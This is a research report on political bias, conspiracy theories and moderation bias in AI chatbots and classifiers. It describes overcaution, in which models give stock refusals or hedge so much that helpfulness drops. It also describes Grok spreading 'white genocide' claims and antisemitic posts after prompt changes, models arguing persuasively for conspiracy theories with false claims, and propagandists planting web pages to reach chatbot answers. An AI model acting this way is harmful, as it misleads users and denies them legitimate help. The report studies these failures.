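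The evidence that AI graders favour their own texts is mixed. Amayuelas and colleagues compared how each of three models rated its own texts with how the other two rated them. Cohere's Command A rated its own texts 12.9 points more even-handed than the others did, but Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini barely favoured their own. In Anthropic's test, the Claude grader ranked two rival models above both Claude models.

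Differences in how strict the graders were caused a bigger problem. On the same 2,419 pairs, Gemini rated 85.9% as even-handed and GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2%. These rates and the agreement statistic that Amayuelas and colleagues report imply that the two graders gave the same verdict on about 88% of pairs, barely more than the 84% expected by chance. An overall score therefore depends heavily on the choice of grader, although the two agreed on which topics were worst and which side got more help.

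Using graders from several companies doesn't remove a bias they all share. If every grader treats a mildly left-wing answer as neutral, they will agree on the wrong score. There are signs of bias in both directions. Khetan and Khetan's graders placed a deliberately balanced answer to the left of centre, which would exaggerate a model's left lean. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models detected extreme bias better on one side than the other, though a model's own position on political questionnaires did not predict its mistakes.

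Comparing graders with people is the obvious check, but it is expensive, and people disagree too. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a compromise that Princeton researchers tried before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In their study, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions in their own accounts, with the chatbot's memory on and off. One grader from Anthropic and one from OpenAI rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). This design at least prevents the company under test from choosing the questions and graders.

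A developer that writes its own test also decides what counts as bias, and that choice may matter more than which model does the grading. Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed and then measures even-handedness. OpenAI counts political opinions and amplified language as faults, and its test has no paired requests for essays on opposing sides. Each company could truthfully report progress on its own test while its model got worse on the other's.

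### Training for neutrality and what it costs

Anthropic writes descriptions of desirable traits, then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit them, a process it calls character training. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as liberal or conservative. Another is informing people without pushing them to change their minds. The system prompt on Anthropic's website adds similar instructions, but companies that build their own products on Claude can leave them out.

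Phan and colleagues tried to train a small Alibaba model, Qwen3-14B, for balance and helpfulness together. They used about 500 requests to praise or criticise something, and rewarded helpful answers. For another 500 or so, which simply asked the model to describe a topic, they first had Gemini write one answer with a covert left-wing slant and one with a covert right-wing slant. The reward for the trained model's answer was then

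reward = (closeness to the midpoint between the two slanted answers) × (helpfulness)

Multiplying the balance score by the usefulness score stops the model from earning a high reward by hedging. With invented numbers, a perfectly balanced but evasive answer might earn 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2, while a slightly tilted but useful one might earn 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7.

The training raised the framing score from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. Those tests used requests much like the ones in training, so the rise from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test is better evidence that the improvement carries over to other requests. But the model learned Gemini's definition of balance. If Gemini's left-wing examples were subtler than its right-wing ones, the midpoint between them would be off-centre, and the training would have given the model the same slant.

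Instructions are easier to use than training, but they can make a model less helpful. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the neutrality instructions from Anthropic's website, its framing score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Many fully helpful answers became partly helpful. The added caveats may be an improvement for someone who wants to understand an issue, but they get in the way of a student who has to argue one side in a debate.

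Neutrality can also make a model less accurate. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer. The problem is harder when the parties disagree about a fact, because a model may have to stay vague about it to avoid being identified as liberal or conservative. False balance on conspiracy theories is a related danger. Anthropic's list of ideal behaviours also requires factual accuracy, but an even-handedness score would not show whether a model had become less accurate in order to seem neutral.

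Withholding opinions also makes a model less candid. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused to choose between policies in Phan and colleagues' test, but the choices it did make placed it left of centre. A rule against volunteering opinions doesn't remove such preferences, and it may make them harder for users to notice when they affect which facts an answer includes. Hall also warns that neutral answers may favour the status quo, and wants developers to state publicly when their models default to neutrality and when they present a conclusion as fact.

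## When do models repeat or support conspiracy theories?

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret work of powerful people. Some such explanations turn out to be true, as with Watergate. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for claims that lack authoritative evidence, such as official documents or expert testimony. By that definition, a claim stops being a conspiracy theory if such evidence emerges.

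A model might state a conspiracy theory as fact, treat it as an open question despite strong evidence against it, or argue for it on request. Auditors have to test these behaviours separately, because a chatbot that always tells curious users the moon landings were real might still write a persuasive argument that they were faked if asked. Describing a theory doesn't count as supporting it, since a rebuttal also has to describe the claim.

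### Where the claims come from

The oldest explanation is that models imitate the many popular falsehoods in their pretraining text. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans tested models on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception, including questions about conspiracies. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while people answered 94% truthfully. The largest models were generally the least truthful, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better. These models predate ChatGPT, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

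Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, is another possible cause. A sycophantic model asked "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" may accept the assumption that the CIA did it.

Many chatbots also search the web and add the pages they find to the prompt, so a false page can lead to a false answer. This is most likely in a "data void", a topic on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

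Finally, a model's answers can depend on how a developer or user tells it to behave. *Behind the Screen* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 filled in a questionnaire about belief in conspiracies, scored from 1 to 5. Its score was fairly low by default, but was 3.91 when it played someone on the far left and 2.92 when it played someone on the far right.

### Answers to a curious user

In November 2024, FitzGerald and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology asked chatbots about nine conspiracy theories, wording their questions as someone who had just heard a rumour might. They tested two versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Perplexity, and Grok in both its ordinary mode and "Fun Mode". The theories included old ones, such as the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, and new ones, such as the claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton the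 month before.

The chatbots usually described the theory, labelled it a conspiracy theory and countered it with facts. Perplexity was the most consistent. Gemini gave stock refusals to 36 questions, especially political ones. Grok's Fun Mode did worst. Asked whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election, it answered that "where there's smoke, there could be fire" and called the truth elusive. It also directed people who asked about 9/11 to websites promoting the inside-job theory, though it warned that experts disputed them.

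The chatbots rebutted the theory in 78% of answers to questions worded as if it were true and in 73% of answers to neutral questions, whereas sycophantic chatbots would rebut it less often when the user seemed to believe it. But some neutral questions, such as why people think Trump staged the attempt on his life in July 2024, can be answered with a description alone, so an answer without a rebuttal may be reasonable. The researchers also asked no follow-up questions, and a believer who kept pressing might have got different answers.

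The assassination of John F. Kennedy was the main exception. All the chatbots tended to avoid taking a position on it and to present theories about the CIA or the Mafia alongside the official finding that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone. One ChatGPT answer mentioned the CIA before Oswald. FitzGerald and colleagues accept that some questions about the assassination remain open, but worry that belief in one conspiracy theory makes people more receptive to others. A model could acknowledge the open questions without presenting the CIA as a leading suspect.

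### False claims in the news

Most other audits cover false news stories in general, only some of which are conspiracy theories. The best-known figures come from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025.

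Part of this rise came from chatbots answering more questions. They declined to answer 31% of the time in 2024 and never in 2025. If all the answers that weren't false debunked the claim, as NewsGuard's categories imply, the share of correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% (18/69) to 35%, which is still a deterioration but much less than a doubling.

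The rate at which chatbots repeat false claims also varies from month to month. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a rate of 20% for July 2025, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports more than 28% for January 2026. Since the claims come from current news, some of this variation may reflect how hard they were to check. The rate also differs between chatbots. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 Claude repeated 10% of the claims and Perplexity almost half.

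NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. For example, every chatbot rejected the premise of a question that asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled. Search engines left the false stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries above search results did so more often than the ordinary links.

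The comparison was lenient on the search engines. They passed if one relevant link on the first page did not simply repeat the falsehood, even if a user would not have opened it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues around the 2024 election learned about as much as people who used search engines.

Chatbots are still unreliable on elections. In May 2026, the company Forum AI reported that nearly 36% of four leading chatbots' answers to election questions contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

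### Planted pages and partisan sites

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It has few human readers, and researchers suspect that it exists mainly to get its stories into chatbots' answers, a tactic called "LLM grooming". Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. The Decoder adds that the test covered 15 false stories.

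Other researchers got a much lower figure in April 2025, when they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin claims and repeated them in two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the claim. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safeguards, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

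Just 34 of the answers cited Pravda sites, nearly all in response to questions about details that mainstream media had not covered. The researchers conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. But successful grooming could produce the same pattern, because a propagandist who floods the web with articles would have most success on subjects nobody else has written about. An article in Lawfare describes how a false story can fill a data void once enough fringe sites have repeated it. The low figure is still good evidence that people who asked ordinary questions were unlikely to receive Pravda's claims as fact.

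The wording of a question can affect which sources a chatbot uses. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) analysed 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from four chatbots in five languages. The chatbots cited sources tied to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to slanted questions, and 24% of answers to demands for material supporting a pro-Russian view. Only two links led to the Pravda network. These rates cover all citations, including any made to dispute the source.

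Chatbots can also cite "pink slime" sites, which are partisan American websites that pose as independent local news. NewsGuard analysts reported in Politico in September 2026 that they had questioned seven chatbots about candidates and issues covered by 12 such sites, six on the left and six on the right. The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of 168 answers, and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). The citation rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. It would probably be lower for election questions in general, because the analysts chose subjects that the sites had written about.

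The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. The analysts suggest this may be because the left-leaning sites publish far more often. If so, a model with no political lean of its own could give answers slanted toward whichever side publishes more, just by using what its search returned.

### Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok, which answers users' posts on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The term refers to the claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are victims of a campaign of extermination. When a user asked about the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer, Grok replied that the claim was "highly debated" and cited reports of murders on farms, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. This reply presented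 the theory as a live controversy without asserting it as fact.

xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, and xAI promised extra checks, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). After the May incident it published Grok's system prompts.

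In early July 2025, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior" and blamed an update containing outdated code for making Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

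xAI also said that it had experimented with the instructions to find the ones responsible. Willison (2025) quotes three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they could easily lead a model to agree with an extremist. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, gave a similar explanation, calling Grok "too compliant to user prompts", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

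xAI insisted that the fault was independent of the underlying model. That is hard to check from outside, since, as The Decoder points out, the company discloses little about Grok's training data or alignment methods. Its experiments compared different instructions, so they can't show whether another model would have praised Hitler under the same ones. Training may have made Grok unusually easy to push in that direction.

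### Persuading people for and against

Chatbots can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo lowered people's belief in a particular theory by about 20%, and that the effect lasted more than two months. Later versions of the experiment showed that the conversations worked mainly because of facts and evidence.

Evidence is scarce just after a crisis, so Costello, Rabb and colleagues repeated the experiment within days of the July 2024 attempt on Trump's life and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 2026). They recruited 472 Americans who suspected a conspiracy in the first attack and 1,042 who suspected one in the second. Some talked to a model that tried to change their minds, some read a list of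 known facts, and the rest talked to a model about something else.

On a 100-point scale, the debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated conversation in both experiments, and by about 6 points more than the list of facts. Almost nothing was known about the gunman just after the assassination attempt on Trump, so the model relied less on evidence than in earlier debunking conversations and more on arguments for withholding judgement. It told one person to distinguish a lack of complete transparency from a deliberate cover-up.

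The evidence that debunking conversations affected beliefs about later events was weaker. Two months after the first experiment, people who had taken part in the debunking conversation were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt on Trump's life. But the conversation about Kirk did not significantly change what people believed about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

Models can also increase people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model instructed to argue for or against it. The table shows the results for participants whose model was told to argue for it.

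| Model | Conversations in which it complied | False claims | Change in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

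When the ordinary GPT-4o argued against the theories, it lowered belief by 12.9 points, so it was about as persuasive against them as for them. Its safeguards made almost no difference. When told to argue for a theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it instead, which shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such requests.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its effect on belief by about two thirds, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory as it laid out the facts. It could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so fact-checking individual sentences would miss much of the problem. Claude raised belief more than Grok or Gemini did, although its share of false claims was about half theirs.

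After GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a conspiracy theory, a second conversation that rebutted its false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. This is reassuring about the experiment, but a chatbot that misled people outside a laboratory would be unlikely to correct them afterwards. People were also more cautious about sharing the theory than about believing it. Debunking made them much less willing to share posts supporting it, while arguments for it had little effect on their willingness to share.

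### Is rejecting a conspiracy theory political bias?

Some conspiracy theories are popular mainly on one side of politics. Republicans are more likely to believe that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, and the claim that Trump staged the attempt on his life came mostly from left-wing social media users. A model that rejects both claims for lack of evidence is not slanted, even if it rejects more theories from one side overall. If a list of popular false theories contained eight from the right and two from the left, an accurate model would reject four times as many theories from the right.

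A chatbot would be unfair if it demanded more evidence from one political side, or if it rebuked one side's believers but reasoned patiently with the other's. The Queensland audit contains a possible example. The chatbots firmly countered the Obama and Hurricane Milton theories, but their rebuttals were considerably weaker for the two theories that accused Trump of staging the assassination attempt or rigging the 2024 election. A conservative could reasonably suspect a double standard.

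FitzGerald and colleagues suggest that the chatbots had less information to draw on because the claims about Trump were recent, and that some chatbots had general restrictions on election questions. Recency can't be the whole explanation, since the hurricane came three months after the shooting. The hurricane theory is also easier to refute, because basic physics is enough to reject the idea that a party controls hurricanes, while ruling out a staged shooting takes an investigation. A fairer test would pair left-wing and right-wing theories that are equally old and equally easy to refute.

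An audit's results also depend on who decides what is false. Many of these audits rely on NewsGuard, which some Republican politicians accuse of bias against conservative outlets. Auditors can reduce this reliance by publishing every claim with the evidence against it, so that readers can check the verdicts themselves.

The persuasion experiments give little sign that debunking works on only one political side. Costello, Rabb and colleagues found that Republicans initially believed the theories about Trump and Kirk more strongly, but found no reliable difference between the parties in how much the conversations changed people's minds. In the experiments where models argued both for and against conspiracy theories, political identification did not reliably predict how easily a model could sway someone.

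### Claims that later gain support

In February 2020 a group of scientists writing in *The Lancet* condemned as a conspiracy theory any suggestion that Covid-19 did not have a natural origin. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. A model that had dismissed that idea outright would have been overconfident, and it would also have looked partisan because the idea was more popular among Republicans.

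A model can reduce this risk by separating the parts of a claim. An accidental laboratory leak, a government cover-up of the leak and the deliberate release of a weapon need different evidence, and evidence of an accidental leak doesn't show that a weapon was released deliberately. A model can also describe how strong the evidence is and what would change its conclusion, much as the model did in the days after the attempt on Trump's life.

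Some claims that a model rejects will turn out to be true. If it gives each of 20 theories a 5% chance, one of them should be true on average, so one such mistake would not show that the model was biased. A better sign of bias would be a long record in which the wrongly rejected claims came mostly from one side, after adjusting for how many claims each side made.

Without web search, a model also keeps repeating the consensus from when its training data ended, even if the evidence has since changed. Web search lets it find a new official report, but it can also find a page planted to mislead, and on a fast-moving story that page may appear first.

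## Does automated content moderation treat groups and political camps unequally?

Social networks use moderation classifiers, which score text for hate and other violations, to help decide what people may post. Most major platforms have automated at least part of this work, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Auditors have repeatedly found that these classifiers score similar text differently depending on who wrote it or whom it is about. It is harder to tell how much these differences lead to unequal removal of posts, and how much of that inequality is unfair.

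### How a score becomes a removal

A classifier typically scores its confidence from 0 to 1 that a post breaks a rule. The platform sets a threshold and removes posts that score above it, or sends them to a human moderator. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) inferred the thresholds of two commercial filters from their outputs, 0.40 for OpenAI's and 0.629 for Mistral's. Neither company explains in much detail how it chose its threshold.

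When a filter removes posts that score above a threshold, a tiny difference in scores can decide whether a post is removed. Suppose an insult scores 0.42 when it is about women and 0.38 when it is about men. With a threshold of 0.40, the filter removes only the insult about women. If the scores were 0.95 and 0.65, the filter would remove both, even though the gap would be more than seven times as large. Readers of an audit that reports only average scores therefore can't tell how many more posts about one group a platform would remove.

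As with hiring cut-offs, raising the score needed for removal shrinks the gap between groups' wrongful removal rates in percentage points but increases their ratio. Suppose the scores of harmless posts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and average 0.45 in one dialect and 0.50 in another. A threshold of 0.5 wrongly removes 31% of harmless posts in the first dialect and 50% in the second, while a threshold of 0.7 removes 0.6% and 2.3%.

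*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) presents a teaching tool that lets users move the moderation threshold themselves. Ghimire argues that the choice of threshold does more harm than the biased score. The paper also tests a popular open classifier, which scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". These ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying scores. If the identity-hate scores were 0.01 and 0.088, for example, no ordinary threshold would remove either text.

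Raising the threshold for flagging posts protects harmless ones but lets more hate through. Commercial moderation services differ widely in this balance. In *Watching the Watchers*, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer tested four of them on 50,000 texts, half of them hateful. Google's service wrongly flagged 41.3% of the harmless texts and missed 12.0% of the hateful ones, while OpenAI's wrongly flagged 8.4% and missed 37.3%.

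### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

The best-known evidence of unequal moderation concerns African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of tweets often used to train classifiers. In the smaller one, of about 25,000 tweets, human raters had labeled tweets in the dialect "offensive" far more often than other tweets (a correlation of 0.42).

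Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels. It wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. It made the opposite mistake more often for white-aligned English, marking 7.9% of offensive or hateful tweets as harmless, compared with 1.1% for African American English.

Overall accuracy hid the problem because it was higher for tweets in African American English (94.3%) than for those in white-aligned English (87.5%). These figures imply that raters had labeled at least 87% of the test tweets in African American English offensive, so a classifier could score well by flagging nearly all of them. The tweets were not a typical sample, because the researchers began collecting them by searching for terms from a hate speech database.

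The 46.3% figure therefore doesn't estimate what happens to ordinary posts. When Sap and colleagues ran the classifier on tweets from people who had reported their race, it was 1.5 times as likely to label African Americans' tweets offensive as white people's. This comparison assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. The false-flag rates don't need that assumption, but they depend on the raters' judgments. If raters wrongly called some harmless dialect tweets offensive, the classifier's flags on those tweets were counted as correct, and the true rate of wrongful flags was higher than the measured one.

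There is good reason to suspect that raters contribute to the bias. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues mentioned earlier, raters who knew about dialect differences scored a dialect tweet's potential to offend anyone at 0.44 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for other raters. Three quarters of the raters were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid looking prejudiced.

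Other researchers soon found similar problems, which Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) review in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. In 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a classifier on each of five collections of tweets, and all five classifiers flagged African American English more often. In 2021, another team found that a popular toxicity service scored many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often use mock insults with each other, which a classifier that reacts to words can mistake for abuse.

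Moderation systems have particular trouble with reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves. Four systems tested on HateCheck in 2021 correctly passed only about 18% to 40% of its harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. They handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, so rude words alone do not explain the errors.

Platforms are moving from Perspective API, a Google service that is being phased out, to language models that apply a written policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four moderation models and four general-purpose ones on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. No system reliably matched their judgments, and all the systems did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. The moderation models did not do consistently better than the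 general-purpose ones.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. But the task was harder for the models than for the community members, because the members were judging each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group. A filter given only the text can't safely rely on that assumption, since the same sentence from an outsider might be an attack. The general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were also much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

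Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five open systems could tell hateful sentences from similar but harmless ones in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew as systems improved.

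They also found that if an audit reports only wrongful flags, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated. A filter that recognises almost nothing in a language will rarely remove harmless posts in it, but will also leave speakers of that language exposed to abuse.

### The same insult about different groups

Filters can treat people unequally because of the dialect they write in, and they can also treat the groups that posts are about unequally. In January 2023 Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 insults, and inserted the names of many groups into each. OpenAI's filter gave higher hate scores to insults about women than to the same insults about men, and higher scores to insults about liberals than to the same insults about conservatives. The left-wing label scored higher in all six matched pairs of political labels that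 Rozado tested, including Democrats and Republicans.

Rozado reports the size of these effects as eta squared, the share of variation in scores that the group's name accounts for. It was 7.8% for women and men, 6.6% for eight ideological labels and 2.4% for four party labels. These figures look small partly because the adjectives also varied in how hateful they sounded. For two groups of equal size, 7.8% corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.58, a difference of more than half a standard deviation.

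The wording of the label also mattered. "Right-wing people" scored higher than "leftists", and "conservatives" higher than "Democrats", so an auditor who compared badly matched labels could have reported the opposite bias. The six matched pairs are much better evidence, but Rozado's charts show average scores, not how many more insults the filter would have removed.

Fasching and Lelkes ran a much larger test of seven systems, using over 1.3 million sentences. They built each hateful sentence from "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and one of 55 hateful phrases, and often added a call to exclude or harm the group. Each group therefore appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences. The table shows average scores for two of the groups.

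| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0.417 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| Google's Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Mistral's moderation filter | 0.943 | 0.970 |

Identical text about "woke people" scored between 0.417 and 0.943 depending on the system, but much of that range reflects differences in how the systems score text in general. Mistral's filter averaged 0.943 across all 125 groups, so it did not give "woke people" special protection. The two filters also have different thresholds, so the difference in scores does not measure the difference in how much they remove.

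Comparisons within a single system are more useful for detecting bias. OpenAI's filter scored attacks on Christians almost twice as high as the same attacks on "woke people", and every system in the table scored the attacks on Christians higher. One group is religious and the other political, so this does not compare left with right. Across the seven systems, scores averaged 0.822 for attacks on groups defined by sexual orientation, 0.786 for groups defined by race and 0.557 for ideological groups.

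When Fasching and Lelkes asked the general-purpose models for both a score and a verdict, the score at which the verdict became "hate speech" also varied by group. For Mistral Large, this threshold was around 0.4 for Christians and around 0.5 for Asian people. The dedicated filters from OpenAI and Mistral used one threshold for all groups, but still treated them unequally because the scores differed between groups.

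The systems also scored praise differently. Mistral's filter gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's averaged 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count high scores for these sentences as false alarms. A platform that bans praise of hate groups would instead count the low scores as failures, so the audit shows that the filters differ but not which one is wrong.

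### Moderators with political leanings

A classifier could learn a political double standard from its training text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested this with RoBERTa, a 2019 model that developers often adapted to classify text. They trained four copies further, each on one kind of text with hateful material removed: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, posts from left-leaning Reddit forums, or posts from right-leaning ones. They then trained all four on the same labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation. Only the political text differed, so it is the likely cause of any consistent difference between the classifiers.

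Overall performance at detecting hate speech barely changed. On one dataset it ranged from 88.3 to 88.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect. The differences were larger for hate aimed at particular groups:

| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
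| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models were better at detecting hate against minorities, while right-leaning ones tended to be better at detecting hate against dominant groups such as men and white people. The results for minorities are fairly consistent, though the gaps are only one or two points. Results for men are mixed, because the model trained on right-leaning news did best and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts did worst.

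When detecting misinformation, the left-leaning models were stricter with right-leaning media and more lenient with outlets such as CNN and *The New York Times*, and the right-leaning models did the reverse. For example, both right-leaning models failed to flag a false claim by Donald Trump about record crime, and both left-leaning models failed to flag a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, Michigan. The original RoBERTa flagged both. The right-leaning models also scored lower overall (86.5 and 86.0) than the left-leaning models (88.6 and 87.8) and the original (88.8).

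Feng and colleagues suggest combining models with different political leanings. Their combination scored 90.9 on misinformation, two points above the best single partisan model. But combining several models often improves accuracy whatever their politics, and they did not report a comparison with a combination of models that lean the same way.

A prompt can create a double standard without further training. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) told open models to adopt personas and had each persona take the Political Compass test. They then used 400 of the most extreme personas for each model as moderators. The personas hardly affected accuracy on ordinary hate speech. Qwen2.5, for example, was right 80.8% of the time without a persona and 81.3% with one.

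The effect was much larger on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled abusive. The table shows the share of these posts that the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, classified as hate speech.

| Target of the post | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% |
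| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |

Civelli and colleagues found that a model given a political persona was more likely to label attacks on that persona's own camp as hate. For posts about liberals, the probability of a hate label was 0.696 with a left-wing persona and 0.510 with a right-wing one, an odds ratio of about 2.2. For posts about conservatives, the ratio was 0.73, meaning the left-wing persona was less likely to flag them. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern, but the smallest text model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged more posts about everyone when it had a left-wing persona.

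No platform is likely to tell its moderation model to act as a political extremist, so the result matters more as a warning about how to check a moderator. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the double standard. Because all the posts were supposed to be hateful, the test can't show whether the personas would also remove legitimate criticism of their own side.

### Can unequal scores be fair?

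One defence of unequal scores is that many policies deliberately protect only some groups. OpenAI's definition of hate, which Chance and Chang quote, covers race, gender, religion, disability and several other characteristics, but not politics. A filter that follows this definition should score attacks on Christians higher than attacks on "woke people", as OpenAI's does. Under this definition, a low score for political insults is not a failure, though the platform may still want to remove them as harassment.

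This defence does not apply to the gaps that Rozado found. A rule against hate based on gender protects men as well as women, so the same insult should break it whichever group it targets. If the rule leaves out politics, it gives liberals no more protection than conservatives. If a company wrote a policy that openly protected only women or only liberals, a filter that enforced it would be applying it correctly, though people could still object that the policy was unfair.

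A stronger defence is that the same words can harm some groups more than others. An insult may be more frightening to people whose group often faces violence, and a platform could reasonably be stricter about insults to disabled people than about insults to the rich. Rozado's ranking partly fits this defence, with disabled, Black and gay people near the top and wealthy people at the bottom. But the filter scored insults about white people higher than those about Native Americans, and gave little protection to poor people or those who had dropped out of school. Differences in vulnerability also do little to explain why Democrats would need more protection than Republicans.

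The ranking may reflect the training examples more than any judgement about harm. *Watching the Watchers* suggests that hateful posts about some minorities are so common in training data that classifiers learn to treat the group's name as a sign of hate. This would raise the scores of both insults to the group and harmless posts that mention it. Hartmann and colleagues later audited five commercial services and found that they removed too much harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. All of these groups had ranked high in Rozado's test, so the extra protection may also limit their freedom to talk about themselves.

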